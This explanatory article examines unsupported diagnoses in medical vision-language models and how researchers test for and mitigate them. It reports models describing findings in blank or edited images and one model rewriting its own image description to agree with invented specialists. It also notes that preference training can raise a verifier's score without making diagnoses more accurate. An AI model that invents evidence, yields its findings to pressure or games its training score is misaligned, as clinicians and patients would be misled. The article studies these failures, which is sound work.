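# Unsupported clinical conclusions in medical vision-language models and their mitigation

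## What makes a diagnosis unsupported, and how preference training works

Medical vision-language models (VLMs) take a medical image and text, such as a question or an instruction, and produce an answer or a draft radiology report. The drafts are fluent but sometimes contain unsupported conclusions, which are diagnostic claims that the available evidence does not justify, even if they happen to be true. Researchers have built verifiers, automatic procedures that accept, reject or score a claim or a whole report, and they now also use the scores to train the models. Such training can raise the score without making the diagnoses more accurate. How this happens depends on what each kind of verifier measures and how the training uses the score.

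Most of this work concerns chest X-rays, because large public collections pair these X-rays with radiologists' reports. MIMIC-CXR, one of the largest, holds 377,110 images from a Boston hospital.

### From image to report

A medical VLM usually joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A small network called the projector maps these vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time. MedGemma, an openly released model from Google, is a typical example. Its 400-million-parameter encoder reduces each 896×896-pixel image to 256 image tokens, which go to a 4-billion-parameter language model along with the prompt (*MedGemma vs GPT-4*, 2025). According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google first tuned the encoder on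 more than 33 million medical image-text pairs. It then trained the combined model on images paired with text, including 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, and finished with reinforcement learning. MedGemma 1.5 keeps the same architecture and adds three-dimensional CT and MRI scans (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

The language model gets information about the film only through those 256 tokens, so a small sign at the edge of the lung can be lost. One possible cause, according to *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), is that training an encoder on report writing mainly rewards broad meaning and may suppress local distinctions that the model doesn't immediately need to predict the report.

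The language model's training objective adds a different weakness. At each step, the model assigns a probability $P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, I)$ to the next token $w_t$, given the earlier tokens $w_{<t}$ and the image $I$. Training raises the probability of the token that the radiologist wrote. As Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, this objective does not require a conclusion to follow from the observations before it. It rewards the model equally whether it predicts the right word because of the image or because radiologists often write that word after the preceding ones.

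Radiology reports separate observations from conclusions. The findings section describes what is visible, and the impression states the diagnostic conclusions. UniRG-CXR, the report generator in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), produces both sections from a frontal chest film, the reason for the examination, and the most recent earlier film and report. Radiologists seldom spell out the step from findings to impression. In *RadGraph*, Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had radiologists mark up 500 chest X-ray reports, using a relation called "suggestive of" for any observation inferred from another. It made up 431 of the 9,251 relations in the training portion, under 5%. Training on such reports therefore exposes a model to many conclusions but few explicit inferences.

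### Three questions about one diagnosis

Suppose a model produces this report (invented, like the patient) for a frontal chest film that came with no clinical history:

> *Findings:* The right costophrenic angle is blunted. The lungs are clear. The heart is normal in size.
>
> *Impression:* Small right pleural effusion. Pneumonia.

The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The fluid collects in that corner and rounds it off. Pneumonia, an infection of the lung, typically shows as a pale patch in the lung itself.

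Now suppose that on the actual film both corners are sharp, that the patient has no effusion, and that a CT scan the same evening finds a small pneumonia behind the heart, where the frontal film did not show it. The two diagnoses then come out very differently:

| Diagnosis | Does the image show the described finding? | Does the diagnosis follow from the findings? | Is the diagnosis true of the patient? |
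|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | No, the angle is sharp | Yes | No |
| Pneumonia | The report describes no sign of it | No | Yes |

The text supports the effusion, which the patient doesn't have, but nothing supports the pneumonia, which the patient does have. Even a lucky guess like this is a problem, because the next patient with an identical film will get the same sentence, and most such patients won't have a pneumonia hidden behind the heart.

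A diagnosis can be wrong even when the model describes the image correctly and makes a reasonable inference, because in medicine a conclusion that "follows from" a finding is usually only likely given that finding. For example, old scarring of the pleura, the lining of the lung, also blunts the angle. If the film had really shown an angle blunted by such a scar, the model would have described it correctly and drawn the usual conclusion, but the patient would have had no effusion.

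All such errors are commonly called hallucinations, a term that does not distinguish between the three questions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as "any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content". Their example of a diagnostic hallucination is a confident diagnosis of pneumonia from laboratory results inconsistent with it, which is a clear failure of inference. The lucky pneumonia diagnosis above is harder to classify under that definition because it is misleading only about the evidence, not about the patient. Kim and colleagues add that readers miss these errors because the wording sounds clinically valid and the logic seems coherent, so it often takes an expert to notice them.

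### Three families of verifier

A verifier's input largely fixes which of the questions it can bear on.

One family of metrics compares the model's report with a reference report that a radiologist wrote for the same image. These metrics don't use the image itself. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained the CheXbert labeller to mark 13 observations in chest X-ray reports, such as pneumonia and pleural effusion, as positive, negative, uncertain or blank, and a fourteenth, "no finding", as positive or blank. The CheXbert score measures how closely the labels of the two reports agree. RadGraph allows a finer comparison because it turns each report into a network of body parts and observations, with links such as "located at".

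GREEN uses a language model as the judge. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained it to count the findings on which two reports match and the clinically significant errors. There are six types of error: a false finding, a missing one, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference lacks, and the omission of a comparison that the reference contains. The score is

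$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

and zero if nothing matches. Say the radiologist wrote of the invented patient: "Costophrenic angles are sharp. Lungs are clear. Heart size is normal." If the judge counts two matches (lungs and heart) and two significant errors (effusion and pneumonia), the model's report scores 2/(2+2) = 0.5.

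In that sum, the pneumonia carries the same penalty as the effusion, although the patient has pneumonia. The reference is one radiologist's account of one film. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) starts from the premise that archived reports systematically leave visible findings unlabelled, so a finding's absence from the reference is weak evidence that it is absent from the film. Experts also differ over what counts as an error. For 200 generated reports that six radiologists had each checked, Ostmeier and colleagues found that any two radiologists' counts of significant errors differed by an average of 0.83 per report.

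A verifier can also check claims against the image. Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, built a network that takes the film and the findings extracted from the model's report. For each finding, it returns a verdict of real or fake and a box marking a location on the film. They created over 27 million synthetic training examples by corrupting radiologists' reports. They switched a finding from present to absent or the reverse, moved it to another place, or replaced it with a different one. A checker of this type ought to reject the blunted angle in the invented report. It is reference-free, meaning it needs no reference report for the case, so it can be used before a radiologist has read the film. It doesn't yet catch findings that the model left out, and the accuracy of its verdicts depends on how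 well it reads the film. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, compared texts instead because they considered a high-quality judge that takes images difficult to obtain.

The remaining family checks internal consistency, and its only case-specific input is the model's own report. *RadHiera* (2025) uses such a check as a training reward. It derives sets of labels from the two sections and penalises impressions that are unfaithful to the findings. Singh and colleagues check reports with a logic solver and a set of clinical rules. Given the invented report and a rule that a blunted angle means an effusion, a consistency check accepts the false diagnosis of effusion and rejects the true diagnosis of pneumonia. The check is working as designed, because it tests only whether the diagnosis follows from the findings. Singh and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the findings describe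 the image correctly.

Some verifiers use more than one source. The one in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) checks a statement against both the radiologist's report and a cited medical text. But none of these designs can directly answer the third question, whether the patient has the disease, because that requires later evidence, such as the evening's CT scan.

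### Direct preference optimisation

Preference training turns verdicts of this sort into changes in the model. Its usual raw material is the preference pair: two outputs for one input, one marked as preferred and one as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on such pairs directly, without fitting a separate reward model first. The loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which training tries to make small, is

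$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)} \quad (i = w, l)$$

Here $x$ is the input (the film and the instruction), $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is its probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the amounts by which training has changed the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model.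 $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

The formula is derived from an older two-step method, which fits a reward $r(x,y)$ to people's preferences and then trains the model to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, in which the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on $x$. The standard model of preferences puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the term that depends only on $x$, which leaves the loss above.

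A worked pair makes this concrete. Let the rejected output be the invented report, and the preferred output a report with sharp angles, clear lungs and no diagnosis. Take $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *LoV3D* (2026), a system for brain MRI. The log-probabilities are made up:

| Output | Frozen copy | Model after some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred report | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected report | −40 | −45 | −5 |

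Before training, the two models are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. At that point the model favours the rejected report by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. After some training, the bracketed term is $0.1 \times (2 - (-5)) = 0.7$. Since $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.668$, the loss has fallen to about 0.403. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's influence is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r_{\text{rejected}} - \hat r_{\text{preferred}})$, where $\hat r$ is an output's implicit reward. This weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.33, so the pair now influences training less.

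The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the trained model's log-probabilities were −44 and −49, the changes would be −2 and −9. The gap would still be 7 and the loss would still be 0.403, but the preferred report would be less probable than at the start. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) infers from this that a model answering questions about microscope slides of tissue can reduce its loss without using what the slide shows. Similarly, a model that learned to write "no effusion" more often on every chest film, regardless of what the film showed, would reduce its loss on this pair.

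### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, does not need preference pairs. For each input, the model generates a group of outputs, and a verifier or other reward function scores each one. The advantage of output $i$ is $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, calculated over the group's scores. Four reports with GREEN scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.21, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the best report and lowers the probability of those in the worst, with a limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The group mean serves as the baseline, which the older method, proximal policy optimisation, estimates by training a second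 large network, the value model, alongside the first. *SDR* (2026), which applies GRPO to chest X-ray reports, observes that the method removes the need for explicit pairs but raises the question of how to design the reward. If all the reports in a group receive the same score, the model learns nothing about them. Training also reinforces every token of the best report in a bad group, including any invented effusion.

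### What "without human labels" means

These methods need more judgements than radiologists can supply. For one of their two models, Hein and colleagues generated four reports for each of 80,000 training examples, giving 320,000 reports to score. By comparison, Ostmeier and colleagues collected 100 pairwise preferences from two radiologists, and Smit and colleagues used 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled, settling disagreements by consensus. Jain and colleagues ran three rounds of practice labelling before their three radiologists, each with at least eight years' experience, began on the real set. Hein and colleagues call the cost of collecting radiologist preferences at scale "prohibitive".

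*CheXalign* ranks the four reports generated for each film by scoring them against a reference report, using either GREEN or a general measure of text similarity. The highest-scoring report becomes the preferred output and the lowest-scoring one the rejected output. If all four tie, the film is dropped. The paper's subtitle describes the training as "without human feedback", which is accurate in the narrow sense that no radiologist judged the reports in the pairs. But each score depends on a reference report that a radiologist wrote during ordinary clinical work.

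*LoV3D* likewise builds its preference pairs "without human annotation". It samples four responses per case, and an automatic verifier scores them. If even the best of the four falls below a quality threshold, the ground-truth response replaces it as the preferred output.

Reference-free verifiers still depend on human work, but it happens earlier. Mahmood and colleagues needed radiologists' reports, which they corrupted to build a checker for new films. Singh and colleagues had a language model draft their clinical rules, which clinicians then audited and refined. "Without human labels" is therefore best taken to mean without new human judgements of the model's outputs. A reference-free verifier could in principle supply training scores for films that no radiologist has reported, which a reference-based method cannot use.

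## Tests that remove or change the image

### Why unsupported conclusions arise

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim and colleagues) attributes hallucinations to training models to predict the next word, which favors likely wording over accuracy and leaves models overconfident. If that is the cause, we would expect a model to keep reporting findings after the image is removed.

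Models can also use the clinical text as a shortcut. A request form that mentions heart failure makes a pleural effusion likely before anyone looks at the film, and exam questions can reveal even more. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) used 60 questions from the Italian State Examination for physicians, all of which call for reading an image. A frontier model had answered 38 of them correctly in all ten runs with the image and all ten without it. A model that works this way would probably follow the text when the text and image disagree.

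Radiologists also write things that the film alone can't justify. If they know that a patient has a fever, they may call a faint patch pneumonia, when in another patient they could read the same patch as a small area of collapsed lung. A model trained on that film and report, but not told about the fever, still learns to write "pneumonia". Reports that refer to earlier scans or leave out visible findings cause related problems. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes fluent, clinically plausible statements that are poorly related to the image, which is what one would expect from such training. Changing a trained model's input can test how well it performs using only likely wording and clinical text, but it can't isolate the effect of these reports, because the fault lies in the training data.

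### Taking the image away

A correct answer on an ordinary benchmark does not show whether the model used the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) therefore supplied no image. Frontier models still wrote detailed image descriptions, with findings skewed towards disease, and still scored highly on medical benchmarks. They scored markedly lower when the prompt told them to guess without an image than when they answered as if they had one.

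A question that assumes a finding can lead a model to describe it. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), Aya-Vision-32B, an open model, was shown an image unrelated to the question and asked what the opacities in front of the right kidney were. It answered that they "appear to be calcifications".

*OpenMedReason* (2026) measured this effect by re-running five models on its own medical benchmark with every image blanked out. Accuracy fell by only about a quarter, from 72.0% to 54.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 67.7% to 50.4% for GPT-5 mini. A separate score for the quality of the written reasoning fell more, by 30–51%. Within that score, recall of medical facts fell least, while perception and the link to the case fell most.

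Current commercial models do much better when the image is obviously empty. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. When given a uniform grey image in 183 cases, none of the models reported the finding, and each asked for a better image. The models' instructions listed that request as a permitted answer, which probably helped.

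Some open models also decline to answer when the image does not show a chest. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) showed several models a photograph of a cat and asked about chest findings. Gemma-4-26B mostly replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

A blank image is a weak test of the newest models because it mainly measures whether they detect that something is missing. A plausible medical image that lacks the finding in question is a harder test.

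### Swapping one film for another

Lotfinia and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to that case. They asked eight open-weight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about films from the MIMIC-CXR family. Five of the systems take images and text, two take only text, and one is a simple image-only classifier. The researchers kept each question the same but replaced the film with another patient's that had either the same or the opposite label for the finding. A system that reads the film should keep its answer when the label is the same and change it when the label is the opposite.

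Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label, and 22% when the new image had the same label and the correct answer stayed the same. The difference, about 31 percentage points, measures how much its answers depend on the finding. The difference was similar for MedGemma 1.5, which has 4 billion parameters (30 points), smaller for Qwen3-VL-32B (23), and largest for the image-only classifier (42). LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B, the largest of the systems that take images, changed its answers about equally often after either kind of swap.

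The text-only MedGemma-27B never saw a film, yet it answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, more than the two models that failed, LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%). On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and also beat Gemma-4-26B. It answered yes to nearly everything, and a constant yes would have scored 100% on those questions. On the questions about whether a finding was present, its balanced accuracy was 49.4%, which is chance level.

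Some unchanged answers are not model errors, because the labels come from radiology reports and contain mistakes. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. Swapping images also changes the patient, the positioning and any tubes or wires along with the finding, so it can't tie an answer to one particular sign.

### Erasing only the lesion

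To isolate the sign, Gurram and colleagues removed the lesion and kept the rest of the picture. They took 219 images with expert outlines of a lesion, from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, and had an image-editing model fill the outlined region with plausible tissue. Each case also had a control edit, in which the same tool filled a region of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Their evidence sensitivity gap is

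$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or declined to decide. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero, and so does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. A model that denies the lesion on 59% of erased images and 12% of control images scores 0.47, roughly the result for Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the nine.

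| Model | Lesion images answered correctly | Erased lesions still reported | Lesion-free images with a finding reported | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small, open) | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
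| MedGemma 1.5 4B (small, open, medical) | 67.4% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 0.283 |

The four commercial models in the table differ by about three points on images that contain a lesion and by twenty on images from which the lesion has been erased, so a benchmark of unaltered images would show little difference between them. Three of them were also tested with a cautionary prompt, solved examples and the highest reasoning setting, and under every condition they still reported more than a third of the erased lesions.

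A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images were edited, still saw the finding on 16 of the 36 erased images. The nine models together reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7–56.1%) on the 20 images that the two doctors accepted as clear, and 64.6% of the time on the other 16. Leftover traces of the lesion therefore explain part of the effect but not all of it, although 20 images is a small sample. It is also unclear whether the surrounding tissue, an instrument in view, the edit itself or something else in the cleared images prompts the models to report the finding.

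Unedited images avoid the problem. Gurram and colleagues paired 103 colonoscopy frames that showed a polyp with polyp-free frames from the same videos. They reported that GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 64.1% of the frames with a polyp and 68.0% of those without one. For Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 68.0% and 78.6%. Adding each model's two rates and subtracting one gives gaps of 0.32 and 0.47, close to those on the edited images.

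All of these designs measure whether an answer depends on the image, but they can't establish that the answer is right. A model that mistook an old pleural scar for an effusion would still pass if it dropped the diagnosis once the scar was erased. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram and colleagues trained on edited images, shows that a model can do well on such a test and still be inaccurate. It scored 0.758 on the main test, far above every commercial model. On new datasets, however, it got only 47.6% of lesion images right, against 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, and it missed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on all 48 films that showed one.

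### Contradicting the image

Clinical text already influenced the answers of early models. Buckley (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two open models on 1,014 cases. The models' accuracy rose steadily with the amount of informative text. In cases they could solve from the image alone, even a mild hint at a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced their accuracy. Human accuracy on the images did not rise with the text.

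Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, measured the same effect in eight newer models. Six were open models with 4 to 11 billion parameters, including two versions of MedGemma. The others were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer releases have since overtaken. The models had to classify 1,000 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, with half in each class. The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite label, and left the other unchanged.

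| Model | Original pair | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the image-swap runs, the original label still counted as correct, so a steady score means the answers followed the text. In the text-swap runs, a model that ignored the film and had got 83% right from the original text would get about 17% right once every text pointed the other way. The two frontier models scored almost exactly that. An instruction to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference.

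GPT-5 was right on 83% of these cases from the text and 67% from the film, so following the text was sensible except when the text was wrong. In these runs it was deliberately made wrong. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text sometimes as the patient's history and sometimes as the radiology report, and a report would largely contain the answer. The drop in performance is therefore a poor estimate of how often models go wrong in a clinic, but it does show that with such text in the prompt, the model's answer is hardly an independent reading of the film.

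Restrepo and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on text because their training data contains far more text than images. An earlier study by the same group, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), examined the models' attention, the weights that set how strongly each input token influences the next word. Attention to the text shifted with each new word, while attention to the image stayed fairly constant. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because attention weights don't show what determined the answer.

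Restrepo and colleagues also placed up to five invented earlier reports, such as a brain MRI or a knee X-ray, before the current case. With all five, LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66 and MedGemma 1.5 from 0.85 to 0.71. GPT-5 fell by only 0.02 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.01, so the weakness is mostly in the small open models. One of the reports had some relevance to the case, because it described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current film.

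The misleading context doesn't have to be text. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, paired 40 real chest radiographs with synthetic photographs of skin, hands or faces. For each radiograph, one photograph showed a sign of the same disease and the other a harmless lookalike, such as acne in place of chickenpox. They tested three current models and counted how often each described a significant abnormality that the harmless photograph did not contain:

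| Model | Photograph alone | With the mismatched radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% | 45.0% |

With 40 photographs per cell, the margins of error are wide, and the rise for Gemini 4 Argon could be due to chance. In one case, GPT-6 Astra identified pale-yellow nail polish when given only the photograph. When the photograph was paired with a radiograph showing fluid around both lungs (pleural effusions), it described the same nails as discoloured, thickened and excessively curved. Nails look like this in yellow nail syndrome, a rare disease that also causes pleural effusions. When the photograph and radiograph did belong together, adding the radiograph helped all three models miss fewer real signs.

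This error is harder to detect than a bad inference. The model changed its description to fit the diagnosis, so comparing the conclusion with the model's own findings would reveal no mismatch.

### General and medical models

Kim and colleagues tested seven general models and four medical ones on medical reasoning and information retrieval, and found that the medical models tended to hallucinate more. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. They conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and reasoning acquired in large-scale pre-training, not from narrow medical tuning. But the general group includes Gemini 2.5 Pro and the medical group includes MedGemma, a small open model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of medical tuning from the effects of model size and age.

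Gurram and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison of medical and general models, at least for images. Among models with 4 billion parameters, the general Qwen3.5 had a larger evidence sensitivity gap (0.338) than the medical MedGemma 1.5 (0.283). At 7 billion, the medical models Lingshu (0.416) and HuatuoGPT-Vision (0.265) had larger gaps than the general Qwen2.5-VL (0.146). Lotfinia and colleagues likewise found that one medical model used the image and another did not. Medical tuning alone predicts little about whether a model uses the image.

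### Firmness and confidence

A clinician who doubts a model's answer can challenge it and see whether the model changes it. If models held to their answers more firmly when they had an image, this would be an easy way to test whether an answer was based on the image. Felizzi and colleagues tested this with their 60 exam questions. They gave a frontier model either the real image (an ECG, a scan or a skin photograph) or a white placeholder of the same size, and told it that it could abstain. They then challenged its answer for ten turns. In one version, the user claimed that three independent specialists agreed on a specific different answer. In the other, the user only asked, "Are you sure about this answer? Reconsider carefully."

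When challenged with the invented specialists, the model changed 94.4% of its answers at the first challenge if it had the real image and 98.1% if it had the placeholder. When the challenge only expressed doubt, it changed 62.5% with the image and 51.8% with the placeholder. Having the real image did not consistently make the model's answers firmer, and they were slightly less firm when the challenge only expressed doubt.

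The transcripts suggest that this happened because the model revised what it reported seeing when it was under pressure. It correctly described tense blisters in one photograph and diagnosed bullous pemphigoid. After the specialists' supposed objection, it described the same blisters as rupturing and changed the diagnosis to pemphigus vulgaris. Given a placeholder instead of an ECG, it first said that the image was empty, then reported a tracing when the user asked whether it was sure, and two turns later said that the image did look empty. Its answer changed at each of the ten turns.

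How often the model changed its answer in response to doubt alone depended on the question. On questions it could answer from the text, it changed its answer 6.8 times in ten turns with the image and 6.4 times without it. On the four questions that required the image, it did so 9.8 times with the image and 10.0 times without it. Frequent changes therefore indicate that a question is hard, but not whether the model had evidence. The model remarked on the blank image in its first reply to 35 of the 60 questions, but still answered the question in 29 of those replies.

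The study is small, covering one exam in one language, with comparisons based on 54 to 56 questions. Only four questions truly needed the image, so there is almost no data on the most interesting group. With the invented specialists, answers given without an image could still be up to 10.5 percentage points more fragile, and the model changed its answers so often (94.4%) that a difference would be hard to detect. A second frontier model changed its answers far less often but also showed little difference, at 34.2% with the image and 36.8% without, on 38 questions. The results are good evidence against a large, usable difference in firmness, but only weak evidence that there is no difference.

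Statistical confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, at least in text-only tests. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 locally run models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. It measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option over repeated runs. Without outside material, confidence averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. Across models and conditions, each extra point of accuracy was associated with 0.4 points more confidence in the wrong answers. The models differed in training data and design as well as size, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of scale.

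Wind and colleagues also varied the material in the prompt. Replacing a single search of a radiology reference site with a multi-step search raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%. Answers that contradicted the clinicians' evidence fell from 11.7% to 9.0%, but harmful errors made with high confidence rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. Only a clinician's explanation, written with knowledge of the right answer, improved every measure. It cut harmful errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, but the models' confidence in the remaining harmful errors was still above 80%.

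## Checks on a finished report before it is released

A check on a draft report before release has only the draft and the patient's film to work with. Erasing lesions and swapping films can show how often a model ignores the image, but neither helps with an individual draft, since there is no lesion-free copy of that patient's film.

### The logic verifier

Singh and colleagues' verifier needs only the draft. It uses proof by contradiction. To test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, it assumes the conclusion is false and checks for a contradiction.

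The first step translates the free text of the findings into statements that are either true or false, such as "the left costophrenic angle is blunted". Call these statements together $F$. The second ingredient is the knowledge base $K$, the clinical rules that a language model drafted and clinicians audited. For each diagnosis $d$, the verifier then passes the formula

$$F \land K \land \lnot d$$

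One check gives the findings, the rules and the negation of the diagnosis to Z3, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a set of statements at once. If no combination can, the diagnosis must be true whenever the findings and rules are, so the findings entail it. If Z3 finds a combination, it is a counterexample, a conceivable patient who fits the findings and every rule but doesn't have the disease.

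The verifier runs this test on diagnoses the report leaves out as well as those it states, so it can also detect omissions. The same statements and rules always produce the same verdict, so any variation between runs must come from the translation.

### A report worked by hand

Take another invented report:

> *Findings:* The heart's width is 60% of the chest's. The left costophrenic angle is blunted.
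>
> *Impression:* Cardiomegaly. Pneumonia.

Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Suppose that the knowledge base holds just four rules, much cruder than a clinician would accept:

- a heart wider than half the chest means cardiomegaly
- a blunted costophrenic angle means pleural effusion
- consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid instead of air) means pneumonia
- a visible pleural line (the edge of a collapsed lung) means pneumothorax

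The check on a cardiomegaly diagnosis starts by assuming that the patient doesn't have it. The findings put the heart at 60% of the chest's width, which under the first rule means the patient does have cardiomegaly, contradicting the assumption. No combination of values is consistent with the assumption, so the findings entail the diagnosis.

The check on the pneumonia claim starts by assuming that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. The findings don't require consolidation, so the solver Z3 can set consolidation to false without contradicting any statement. The findings therefore don't support the report's claim of pneumonia.

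| Diagnosis | In the impression? | Can findings, rules and "not the diagnosis" all hold? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | Yes | No | Supported |
| Pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Unsupported |
| Pleural effusion | No | No | Missed |
| Pneumothorax | No | Yes | Correctly excluded |

"Correctly" in the last row means correctly given the findings. The verdict on pneumothorax would be the same even if the model had overlooked a pleural line on the film.

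### Reading the audit's numbers

Singh and colleagues ran the verifier on reports from seven VLMs across five chest X-ray benchmarks. They distinguish "conservative observation", in which a model describes so little that hardly any diagnosis follows from its findings, from "stochastic hallucination", in which a model adds diagnoses its findings don't support. Scores based on wording don't separate these two failures.

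The audit's main measures are soundness and completeness, and they need care. Let $S$, $U$ and $M$ be the numbers of supported, unsupported and missed diagnoses. The printed definitions are

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{S}{S+U}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{S}{S+M}$$

which are the usual formulas for precision (the share of claims that are right) and recall (the share of what should be claimed that is claimed). But the results table lists precision separately, and for MedGemma-27B it gives a soundness of 0.98 and a precision of 0.79. The printed formula can't produce both, and the paper states no averaging rule that would explain the gap. Every row of the table does fit a different pair of formulas:

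$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{U}{N}, \qquad \text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{M}{N}$$

where $N$ counts every pairing of a report with a diagnosis on the list, including all the correctly excluded ones.

In the worked report, one of the two claims is unsupported, so precision is 50%, but with four diagnoses on the list, soundness under the second formula is 75%. Adding ten more diagnoses that the report neither claims nor implies raises soundness to 93%, even though the report is no better. A model that returned blank reports would score 100% on both measures, which is a problem for an audit meant to expose conservative observation.

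Precision is therefore the figure to use for individual claims. About one in five of the diagnoses that MedGemma-27B wrote did not follow from its own findings. The 0.98 means that an unsupported claim appeared in about one pairing in fifty. Together, the two numbers imply that the model claimed only about a tenth of the diagnoses it could have claimed.

### Deleting what the solver rejects

The obvious way to use the verifier is to delete every diagnosis that Z3 can't derive from the report's findings, so that all the remaining diagnoses follow from them. To test whether a larger share of the remaining diagnoses are also true, Singh and colleagues used the labels of two public collections, CheXpert from Stanford and the chest X-rays of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They report that the filter significantly increased soundness and precision.

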